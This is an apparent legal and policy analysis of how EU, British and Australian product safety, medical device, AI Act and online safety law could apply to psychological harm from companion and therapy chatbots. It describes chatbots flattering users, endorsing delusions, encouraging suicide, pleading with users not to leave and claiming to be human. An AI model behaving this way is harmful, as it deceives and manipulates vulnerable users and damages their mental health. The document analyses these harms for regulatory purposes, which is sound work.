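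Under the principle, a maker with reasonable grounds to suspect that its chatbot worsens depression has to address the possibility before the science is settled. Writing in the technical file that nobody has proved harm is not enough. In the United States, a maker that has made no health or safety claims can usually wait for an agency to prove its case.

### How authorities grade a risk

When an authority acts against a dangerous product, it must also grade the risk, because the grade decides whether it has to alert the rest of the EU. The method is binding. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) requires the authority to write a "harm scenario", a sequence of up to five steps that leads from the product's hazard to an injury by the shortest path. The authority estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the estimates together. It then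 places the injury on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Level | What the Commission means by it | Possible example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Basic treatment is enough, and the person can function more or less normally | Several bad nights |
| 2, moderate | A hospital visit may be necessary but usually not admission; functioning suffers for at most six months | A bout of anxiety that needs treatment |
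| 3, severe | Normally requires admission and affects functioning for more than six months, or causes permanent loss of function | A long psychotic illness |
| 4, life-threatening | Could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability | Suicide |

A grid combines severity with probability to grade the risk as low, medium, high or serious. A level 3 injury is a serious risk if it will happen to more than one user in 1,000 during the product's lifetime. For a level 4 injury, the threshold is one in 10,000.

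Take a companion chatbot that tends to agree with its users. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1 user in 100 tells the chatbot about a paranoid belief, and that the chatbot keeps endorsing the belief in 1 of every 5 such cases. Of the users it encourages in this way, 1 in 50 becomes psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well, and half of those spend time in hospital and cannot function normally for more than six months. The probability of the whole scenario is

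1/100 × 1/5 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/50,000.

The Commission calls that frequency "unusual", and for a level 3 injury the grid gives a medium risk. If 1 in 5 encouraged users became psychotic, instead of 1 in 50, the overall probability would be 1 in 5,000 and the risk would be high. Nobody has measured these probabilities well, so a tenfold error in one step is quite possible.

The authority must grade every scenario separately and use the highest result. Two more invented scenarios show how much depends on this:

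| Scenario | Calculation | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, as above | 1/50,000 | 3 | Medium |
| A user mentions suicide (1/100), the chatbot encourages it (1/50), and the user dies as a result (1/100) | 1/500,000 | 4 | Medium |
| A user talks to the chatbot every night (1/5) and becomes anxious and sleepless as a result (1/10) | 1/50 | 1 or 2 | Medium if level 1, serious if level 2 |

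With these numbers, the deaths alone would not make the chatbot a serious risk. It would be one only if the authority classified anxiety and lost sleep as a moderate injury. Harm to one user in fifty is a large public health problem, so this result is not absurd, but the grade could depend on whether the authority judges that insomnia calls for a doctor.

### Where a scale for physical injuries fits badly

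The severity scale has a gap between levels 2 and 3. Someone who is too depressed to work for nine months but is never admitted to hospital has been ill too long for level 2, which has a six-month limit. They may not qualify for level 3 either, because it normally requires admission or a permanent loss of function. This problem seldom arises with a broken hip, because patients with worse fractures are more likely to be admitted. Many people with serious depression are never admitted, and admission can depend as much on the supply of psychiatric beds as on how ill they are.

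Some of the other criteria apply only to physical injuries. Assessors have to consider which part of the body the product injured, and level 1 refers to first aid and excessive pain. The hazard tables are also biased towards physical harm. *Safety Gate*, a guide by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), tells assessors to look for hazards in groups such as size, shape and surface. An assessor following this list would find the choking hazard in an AI toy but might never consider what the toy says.

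It is also difficult to multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to harm. An engineer can drop a car seat a hundred times to find out how often the handle breaks. Testers can measure how often a chatbot endorses a paranoid belief, but they cannot ethically test how often endorsement makes a person ill. That estimate has to come from studies of people who chose to use chatbots, where cause and effect are hard to separate. Dependence also develops through hundreds of small exchanges, and the result can change with how assessors divide them into steps.

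The number of people who use a product doesn't affect its rating on the grid. If the invented companion had 20 million users, the suicide scenario would mean 40 deaths, and the risk would still be rated medium. The CPSC's test for a substantial product hazard does include the number of defective products. The grid also leaves out benefits, such as the comfort a chatbot gives to other users. An authority would have to consider those when it decides which risks are "compatible with the product's use".

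An authority can sometimes skip the calculation, because the Commission's rules presume a serious risk when a product is linked to probable level 3 or 4 harm and either consumers cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves or the company has not told them how. The harm must be inherently linked to the product's hazard. A person who has come to share a delusion with a chatbot fits the self-protection condition rather well, but it would be difficult to prove that the harm was probable.

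The rules also presume that a product poses a serious risk, the highest category, if the company has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn it. This makes sense for a faulty heater. But a chatbot company that withdrew a model for flattering users too much could be treated as having conceded a serious risk, so it has a reason to describe the change as a routine upgrade.

### Alerts, recalls and bans

The Safety Gate is the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. When a national authority or a company takes corrective action over a serious risk, the authority must report it through the system within four working days. The Commission checks the report within another four working days and passes it to the other member states, which report any action they take on the same product. The main details are published on a public website. Authorities may also use the system for less serious risks.

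When one EU country's authority decides that a product is dangerous, authorities in the other 26 must presume that it is, although they can investigate for themselves and disagree. If the Italian authority decided that a companion chatbot was dangerous, its maker would start at a disadvantage in every other EU country.

Authorities can also order online marketplaces to remove an offer of a dangerous product, and the marketplace must act within two working days. Cooley understands that the Commission thinks app stores could count as marketplaces. If they do, an authority could have a companion app removed from the main app stores without first winning a case against an overseas developer, though people who had already installed the app would still have it.

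The GPSR defines a recall as a measure aimed at the return of a product, but the general duty to correct a dangerous product is more flexible. The Commission's examples of corrective measures include stopping sales and issuing warnings. A company could also bring a chatbot "into conformity" by changing the model.

The Commission can act directly if a product presents a serious risk that other EU procedures cannot handle and that only EU-wide action can remove. It may then ban or restrict a whole category of products for a limited time, or set conditions such as sample testing. To do this for companion chatbots, it would need to show that the risk was serious, which again depends on the grid.

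The GPSR's 2026 amendment does not change any of this. It added three articles on emergency procedures, which took effect on 29 May. They apply only when the EU has declared an emergency in its internal market, and only to goods it has designated as relevant to the crisis. They are meant for shortages of essential supplies, and they do not widen the definition of a product or mention mental health.

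### Whether any authority has used the GPSR this way

As of early December 2026, no national authority is publicly known to have used the GPSR against a chatbot or an AI toy. Safety Gate alerts are still overwhelmingly about physical and chemical dangers. Euronews (2025) reported that toys accounted for 15% of alerts, electrical appliances for 10% and motor vehicles for 9%. STC (2026), a testing organisation, collected alerts from June 2026 about products including a toy drone that could catch fire, a child's car seat with a weak handle and a baby swing that could strangle the child.

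Weak enforcement may explain the absence of cases better than any gap in the law. The European consumer group BEUC told Euronews that lack of enforcement is a bigger problem for product safety than lack of legislation. Authorities that struggle to inspect parcels of cheap toys are unlikely to have staff who can test whether a language model flatters its users.

They also lack information. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health* says nobody has systematic data on which products Europeans use for mental health, how many people use them or what harm results. It also argues that many of these tools appear to fall outside existing legislation. That claim is too strong if the Commission is right about chatbots, but it fairly describes what has happened in practice.

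AI toys are a less natural starting point for the GPSR than for the CPSC, because new toys have their own EU safety law. Under the new toy regulation, the GPSR is the main law only for second-hand toys already on the EU market. For new toys, it covers the risks that toy law leaves out, which the Commission says can include certain aspects of new technology. An inspector worried about what an AI toy says would first have to work out which law applies to the conversation.

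Amazon's removal of AI toys could matter in the EU as well, because the Commission's rules also presume a serious risk when a marketplace voluntarily removes a product listing. Giella (2026) reported on 3 December in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the toys came from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay, while AI companions for adults stayed on sale. If the removals extended to Amazon's European sites, a national authority could send an alert about one of these toys without having to estimate how likely it is to harm a child.

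## How EU medical device law and the AI Act treat the same chatbots

Two other EU laws deal with chatbots more specifically than the GPSR. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers all AI systems. It bans a few practices and puts light duties on most other systems.

### The maker's intended purpose

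The MDR's definition of a medical device explicitly includes software, provided it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The software's "intended purpose" is the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and sales statements, and in the clinical evaluation.

This is narrower than the American test, under which the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, says that whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does, not on how it works. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2012 that a system for recording the brain's electrical activity is not a medical device if the maker does not intend it for medical use.

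In a recital to the MDR, legislators stated that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. These exclusions fit ChatGPT and most wellness apps quite well. A general-purpose chatbot therefore doesn't become a device because people use it for purposes close to mental health care, even if millions do so and the company knows. In the United States, the company's knowledge would at least count as evidence that the chatbot is a device.

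Advertising can still bring a chatbot within the MDR. If a company's app store page offers "an AI therapist for your depression", a line in the terms of service denying any medical purpose would not cancel that claim, because the MDR defines a product's intended purpose partly by the manufacturer's promotional material.

Two little-noticed powers in the MDR could also matter for companion chatbots. Under Article 4, a member state can ask the European Commission to decide whether a product or group of products meets the definition of a device. The Commission would still have to apply the intended-purpose test, so this would mostly help with borderline wellness apps. Article 1(5) goes further by letting the Commission extend the MDR to products with no medical purpose if their characteristics and risks resemble those of a medical device. Legislators used the same approach for cosmetic contact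 lenses, skin fillers and brain stimulators sold to healthy people.

A companion chatbot that comforts depressed users resembles a therapy chatbot in both respects, so the Commission could argue for adding it to the list. But everything on the list so far acts physically on the body, and the Commission would also have to write technical specifications for safe companion chatbots, which nobody has done.

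### Rule 11 and the risk class

A device's class determines who checks it. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. The maker of an ordinary Class I device declares that it complies. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent certification organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the device first.

Before the MDR, most standalone medical software was in Class I, according to the law firm Sidley's *Software as Medical Device* (2019). The MDR's Rule 11 moved much of it into higher classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now in Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (Class IIb) or death or irreversible deterioration (Class III). Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in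 Class I.

The official interpretation, which is not legally binding, is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which representatives of the member states revised in June 2025. In two of its examples, both about cognitive therapy, software is in Class IIa if a specialist uses its output to decide which therapy the patient needs, and in Class III if it makes its own diagnosis and adapts its treatment of depression accordingly. The Class III example falls under a separate rule for treatments that adjust themselves. A generative chatbot that assessed a patient's mood every evening and chose the next exercise would closely resemble that example.

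A maker who wanted to avoid a notified body could argue that its chatbot is "other software" in Class I, because the conversation is itself the treatment and provides no information for a decision. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would leave a chatbot for depressed people with less outside scrutiny than an app that helps a doctor choose between two drugs. The argument would fail for any chatbot that tells users how ill they are or whether to see a doctor.

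The guidance treats software as modular, so one app can contain a medical device alongside functions that are not devices. If OpenAI added a depression test to ChatGPT and promoted the test as a diagnostic aid, it could be a device without the rest of ChatGPT becoming one.

National authorities enforce the MDR, but competitors sometimes can too. In 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled in a dispute between two companies that a dermatology app sold as Class I belonged in at least Class IIa. App stores may also have duties under the MDR. Mondaq's *EU Confirms App Stores and Developers Are Subject to Medical Device Laws* reports that guidance from June 2025 treats app platform providers as economic operators, which gives authorities someone to approach when a developer is hard to reach.

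### What a therapy chatbot needs for a CE mark

The CE mark is the maker's statement that a product meets EU requirements. No government agency approves devices as the FDA does. To put the mark on a therapy chatbot, the company must show that the chatbot achieves its intended purpose and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company needs a clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical evidence, a quality management system, and a risk analysis that covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A company selling a chatbot for mild depression would therefore have to plan for suicidal users.

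The MDR does not require a randomised trial for every device. A company can sometimes rely on published data about an equivalent product, though it would have trouble showing that a generative chatbot was equivalent to a scripted one. After launch, the company must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and within 10 if someone has died. As under the GPSR, a serious deterioration in someone's health counts as a serious incident even if it is temporary.

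Several digital treatments for mental illness carry the CE mark. Deprexis, a German program for depression, is the closest to a chatbot. It simulates a dialogue by explaining an idea from cognitive behavioural therapy and having the patient pick a reply from a written list. German doctors can prescribe it, which required both a CE mark and evidence that it benefits patients. Because people wrote every line in advance, a notified body can learn little from deprexis about how to assess a program that composes its own replies.

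A large language model can also obtain EU medical device certification. Prof. Valmed, a German system that answers doctors' clinical questions, received a Class IIb certificate in 2025. But its users are professionals who can spot a bad answer, and it does not treat patients through conversation.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to chatbots. The bans don't depend on a product's intended purpose, so companies can't avoid them by making no medical claims.

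Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. This must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

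The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count psychological harm as significant harm if it is serious enough. Like the GPSR guidelines, they do not bind courts. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says the threshold depends on context, with severity and cumulative effects among the factors. Cumulative effects matter for chatbots because dependence may build gradually.

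One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. Few official documents describe the alleged harms of companion chatbots so directly. But the example illustrates what psychological harm can be, and an authority would still have to prove the other conditions.

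A companion chatbot that pleads with users not to log off would be a fairly good test case. The pleading is an emotional technique that works by changing what users decide to do, and the company's own data would show whether they stayed. The authority would then need evidence that staying was likely to harm them significantly.

The ban is harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion, because agreeing is not obviously a manipulative technique. The Act does not require an intention to cause harm, and the European Commission considers that a system may be manipulative because it learned manipulative techniques in training. Both points weaken a company's defence that it never set out to manipulate anyone. A model could learn flattery in training if developers reward it for replies that users like.

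The ban on exploiting vulnerability is less useful than its wording suggests. It covers children because of their age and people with long-term mental impairments because of their disability. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban also covers people in a "specific social or economic situation", but the guidelines exclude loneliness from this category because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult with no disability, or someone in a short crisis after a bereavement, would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

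The bans also allow ordinary influence. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that steers people towards quitting smoking is allowed even though they suffer some discomfort, because the discomfort is temporary and quitting benefits their health. A therapy chatbot that makes a patient anxious by encouraging them to face a phobia is probably allowed for the same reason.

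### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are told clearly, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

A single notice at the start that the user is talking to an AI is probably enough for ChatGPT, but it may not be enough for a companion chatbot whose character later insists that it is human, as characters on Character.AI allegedly did to Megan Garcia's son. The company could point to its notice, but Article 50 concerns how the system is designed, and a system that contradicts its own notice informs people poorly.

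Article 50's disclosure duty is easy to comply with but probably prevents little psychological harm, because most people who become attached to a companion chatbot already know it is software. Article 50 also doesn't require a company to say that no clinician supervises the chatbot, a fact that would be more useful to someone relying on it for advice.

### Why most companion chatbots are not high-risk

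The Act's most demanding rules, on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under certain other EU laws, as a therapy chatbot in Class IIa or above does. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Annex III does not list companionship or emotional support, so a companion chatbot is usually outside these rules, however many vulnerable people use it. Legislators named the GPSR as the safety net for AI products that are not high-risk.

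One possible exception is emotion recognition, which Annex III includes and the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A companion that judged a user's mood from their tone of voice could be high-risk, while one that inferred the same mood from typed words would not be. This distinction makes sense for surveillance but has little to do with whether a companion makes people ill.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a Class IIa therapy chatbot has to comply with the MDR and with Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act, but not with the high-risk rules.

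### Who enforces the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce Articles 5 and 50, but the Commission's AI Office can supervise a chatbot if the same company developed both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. This applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whereas a start-up's companion chatbot running on a licensed model would remain with a national authority. A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 50, the limits are €15 million or 3%.

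The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under the General Data Protection Regulation. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly over its age checks, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone ill. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, an authority would have to show at least that significant harm was reasonably likely.

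### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Injured users will soon have a stronger claim in court. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It counts software as a product, even when people use it only over the internet, which avoids the dispute about hosted chatbots under the GPSR. It also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed depression could qualify but ordinary distress would not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people without proof of fault. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though courts can order disclosure of evidence and may presume either point in technically complex cases. A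 company may argue that a harmful reply is information, which the directive's recitals say is not a product. The directive gives regulators no new powers. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers remained split over whether to add separate liability rules for AI.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed two laws in the autumn of 2026 that deal more directly with dependence, but neither has passed yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

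The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices, its nearest equivalent to the FTC's Section 5. It would ban traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An authority could then challenge a companion chatbot that manipulates people into talking for longer, even if they never spend money.

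The proposal also covers more kinds of vulnerability than the AI Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes a test that includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Bereavement could meet this test, and perhaps severe loneliness could too. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

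A draft that leaked shortly before publication contained specific provisions on chatbots, according to press reports. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), Eastmoney's Chinese summary of those reports, says that users would have the right to switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to keep them engaged. This would help people who are worried about their own use, but it would do less for someone who regards the chatbot as their closest friend and doesn't want to switch it off. The draft also blacklisted fake notifications suggesting that somebody has contacted the user. A chatbot message such as "Luna misses you" comes close to this, although the maker could reply that the user knows Luna is a chatbot.

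### The proposed KIDS Act

The other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September, protects only minors but is more demanding. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companions if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and assess the risks before release. All but small firms would also have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

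Under the same article, a chatbot could not by default reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception is necessary because a chatbot may otherwise miss the danger to a teenager who mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. But it also requires the company to store and analyse the most sensitive conversations to determine which ones the chatbot may reuse.

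Roeingh doubts that providers can tell when attachment becomes dependency, and points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. The first problem is more serious, because a provider would have to predict before release which features are likely to make a child dependent, and a test lasting a few days could easily miss a dependence that takes months to develop. The gap on training may be smaller than it looks, because the article covers the system's behaviour, and a company whose model is too affectionate may have to retrain it to comply.

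## How regulators in Britain, Australia and Canada divide the task

Britain, Australia and Canada define a medical device by its purpose, much as the US and the EU do, so a companion chatbot whose maker makes no medical claim usually falls outside device law in all three. Australia's online safety regulator, however, already enforces rules for companion chatbots, and Britain's covers some of them and should soon cover more. Canada has no established equivalent, although its product safety statute defines danger more broadly than the American one does.

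### Britain's medical device regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised in July 2026, mental health software must have a medical purpose and "sufficient functionality" to count as a medical device.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as monitoring or treatment, for symptoms at levels "considered diagnosable or clinically relevant". The maker doesn't have to name an illness. An app for "low mood" can qualify if its maker implies that people with depression could use it. A sleep app meant only for people whose poor sleep is not part of a disorder does not qualify, but it would if its maker also claimed it can prevent depression. An app that reduces stress in people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, even if the stress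 is mild.

The MHRA also considers what typical users understand and "how a product is actually being used", as well as what the maker says. In one of its examples, a company's website says an app is for well-being, but health professionals regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The MHRA says the company should either treat the app as a medical device or remove any suggestion of a medical use, and make sure professionals don't recommend it and nobody uses it for a medical purpose.

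The MHRA probably doesn't intend this advice to make ChatGPT a medical device, though it would if read literally, because OpenAI can't stop people from using ChatGPT for their depression. In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA wrote that a general-purpose large language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes. The legal definition also depends on what the manufacturer intends, and guidance can't change that definition. The developer of a small companion app has more reason to worry if a clinic starts recommending the app to depressed patients, because the MHRA treats a recommendation by a National Health Service (NHS) service as a sign of medical purpose.

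The functionality test separates scripted software from software that composes its own replies. An app that only displays fixed lessons, like chapters in a digital book, is not a device, even if the lessons are for people with depression. If the app personalises its output or uses AI, the MHRA rates it as high functionality. One of its examples is an "AI coach / companion / therapist" that answers compassionately and may suggest exercises. Even a sign-in form is high functionality if a generative chatbot asks the questions. High-functionality software must also have a medical purpose to count as a device, so most companion chatbots still fall outside the definition. The FDA's policy on low-risk tools doesn't directly distinguish scripted software from software that composes its own replies.

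A therapy chatbot that qualifies as a medical device may get little outside scrutiny in Great Britain. Under current British rules, software that makes no diagnosis will often be in Class I, so its maker can certify it without an independent assessment. EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, where the MHRA expects almost all such software to be at least Class IIa and therefore need outside approval. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, and the MHRA says apps sold through them must meet both sets of rules. The MHRA has also added AI therapy chatbots to its guidance on which incidents device makers must report, according to its newsletter.

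### Whether British product safety law covers software

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), part of the Department for Business and Trade, oversees general product safety with help from local trading standards officers. Its main legislation in Great Britain is *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005*, which are based on an old EU directive and stayed in force after Brexit. Since December 2024, Northern Ireland has instead applied the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), according to *General product safety regulations*, a government guide for businesses.

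The 2005 regulations cover products "intended for consumers or likely, under reasonably foreseeable conditions, to be used by consumers". Like the GPSR, they cover foreseeable as well as intended use, and they don't expressly require a product to be tangible. It is harder to determine whether a hosted chatbot is a product or a service. The definition includes products that consumers receive "for their own use" as part of a service, but excludes "equipment used by service providers themselves". A chatbot company could argue that its model and servers are excluded equipment, like a restaurant's oven. OPSS could reply, as an EU authority might under the GPSR, that the customer operates the chatbot.

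The company probably has the better argument in Britain. The European Commission relies on the words "any item" in the GPSR, which, as Mason Hayes & Curran noted, replaced a narrower definition. Great Britain still uses the older wording, so OPSS can't make the same argument.

Parliament has since made the limit explicit for future rules by defining a product as a tangible item in the *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*, as Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains. Section 2 of the Act still lets ministers set requirements for a product's components, "whether tangible or intangible", and intangible components include software. Ministers could therefore regulate the chatbot inside a toy panda, but not the same chatbot as a standalone app.

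Mental illness might count as a risk under the 2025 Act. Madders (2025), then a business minister, told Parliament that a product presents a risk under the Act if, among other things, it could endanger people's health or safety in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. That test does not limit health to physical health. But the Act mainly gives ministers powers to make regulations, so no new duties would apply to an AI toy until ministers had used those powers.

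### Which chatbots Ofcom covers

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological harm". That definition rules out the argument that the CPSC's leadership makes in the United States. Ofcom's remit is still a problem, because it depends on what a service allows people to do.

The Act covers services that let users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

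Character.AI probably falls within the Act because its users make characters for other people to talk to. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) addressed this kind of service after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gordons, confirms that user-made chatbots and chatbot output shared with other people can both be in scope. ChatGPT can search the web, so at least that function should be covered too. But the law firm CMS thinks Replika, which lets people talk to a companion but not to other users, may not be covered.

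The Act could therefore cover a general assistant but not an app built to act as someone's partner. Web search and sharing also have little to do with whether a chatbot makes people ill. A private conversation may be more dangerous than a shared one for someone with a delusion, because nobody else sees it and disagrees.

The duties also leave gaps for chatbots the Act covers. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even if it is legal. For adults, the main duties concern illegal content. A chatbot may make an adult seriously ill by repeatedly agreeing that their family is poisoning them, without producing anything illegal.

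Ofcom has started to investigate AI services. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* describes investigations of X, over its chatbot Grok, and of Novi Ltd, which runs a generative AI service called Joi.com. The investigation of X was about sexualised images, not mental health. It also showed that Ofcom's remit can be arbitrary. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone version of Grok in the same way, according to the culture department (DCMS) announcement *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

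### What Parliament changed in 2026

In March 2026, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Online Safety Act applies unevenly to generative AI, and that services which draw only on their own model and have no sharing function "remain unregulated". Their solution became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the government amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover any internet service that can generate content with AI.

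The new power took effect in late April but does not itself impose duties. On 8 December, DCMS opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Once a chatbot is fully covered, its provider will have to assess and reduce the risk that it produces illegal content. Ofcom can then fine companies that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

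This would cover some of the worst cases, but not most psychological harm. Parliament limited the power to illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for certain serious crimes. Encouraging suicide is a crime, but flattering someone, reinforcing a delusion and making someone dependent generally are not. The suicide offence also raises a legal difficulty, because in England and Wales it requires an intention to encourage or assist suicide. A company could argue that none of its staff had that intention, so the regulations may need to specify whose intention counts when a model wrote the words.

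Another section of the Act could improve the evidence about deaths. Once it is in force, coroners in England and Wales will normally have to notify Ofcom within five working days when a child aged 5 to 17 dies, so that Ofcom can order internet services to preserve information about the child's activity. American emergency departments have no comparable way to find out that a patient had been talking to a chatbot. The British government will decide by regulation which kinds of service automatically receive these orders, and if it leaves out companion chatbots, the most relevant conversations could still be lost.

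The government is using another law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, to restrict children's access to chatbots. Parliament rejected an immediate ban on social media for under-16s and instead used the Act to give ministers a broad power to restrict access (DLA Piper, 2026). In June, the government announced that only adults would be allowed to use "romantic companion" chatbots, which it described as designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play (Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*). In July, it added mandatory breaks for under-18s who use AI chatbots to its plans (MLex, *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18*, 2026). The government has promised the first regulations on children's online safety by the end of 2026, and the changes are due to start in spring 2027 (DCMS, *Fact sheet*, 2026).

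CMS reports criticism that the ban on romantic chatbots could miss general companion apps whose users create their own characters and become dependent on them. That seems right, since a teenager can become just as attached to a chatbot that plays a sympathetic older sister. The mandatory breaks could cover more of these cases because they limit the length of conversations whatever role the chatbot plays. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship, but the planned restrictions would not protect the adults.

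### Australia's medical device exclusions

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices in Australia. The definition of a device in the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 expressly includes software and covers products that the supplier intends for the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". The TGA infers this intention from labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents. A companion chatbot that its maker sells only as a friend is therefore not a device, even if many depressed people confide in it.

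Australia also excludes some software that does have a medical purpose. In February 2021, the government removed several categories from the TGA's remit. One covers digital mental health tools, such as cognitive behavioural therapy programs, if they follow established clinical practice guidelines and cite and display them for users to check. This exclusion goes further than the FDA's enforcement discretion, because the FDA could start enforcing its requirements for a low-risk device at any time, while the TGA could regulate a qualifying tool only after the exclusion was changed.

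A scripted course can meet this condition more easily than a generative chatbot, because a chatbot that cites a guideline may give replies that do not follow it. The TGA could reasonably argue that such a chatbot is still a device. But makers first decide for themselves whether an exclusion applies, so if the maker disagreed, the chatbot might reach patients before anyone had examined it.

### Whether the ACCC can act on mental injury

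Australia's general product safety regulator is the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which also does much of the work that the FTC does in the United States. Its main statute, the Australian Consumer Law, is clearer about software than most because its definition of "goods" includes "computer software". It defines consumer goods as those intended or likely to be used for "personal, domestic or household use or consumption".

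In 2016, Australia's Federal Court held that Valve had supplied goods when it sold computer games through its online store, Steam. Valve's customers downloaded the games to their own computers, so the case is a good precedent for a companion app that runs on a phone but a weaker one for a model that stays on the company's servers. If a court treated a hosted chatbot as a service, the safety powers would mostly not apply, because they cover only services connected with consumer goods, such as installing or repairing them.

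If the chatbot is a consumer good, a minister can ban it or order a recall where it appears that the goods "will or may cause injury to any person", including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. The minister usually acts on the ACCC's advice, and can order a recall only if a supplier has not taken satisfactory action to prevent the injury. The word "may" sets a fairly low threshold, so a minister would not have to prove that a chatbot had already made anyone psychotic.

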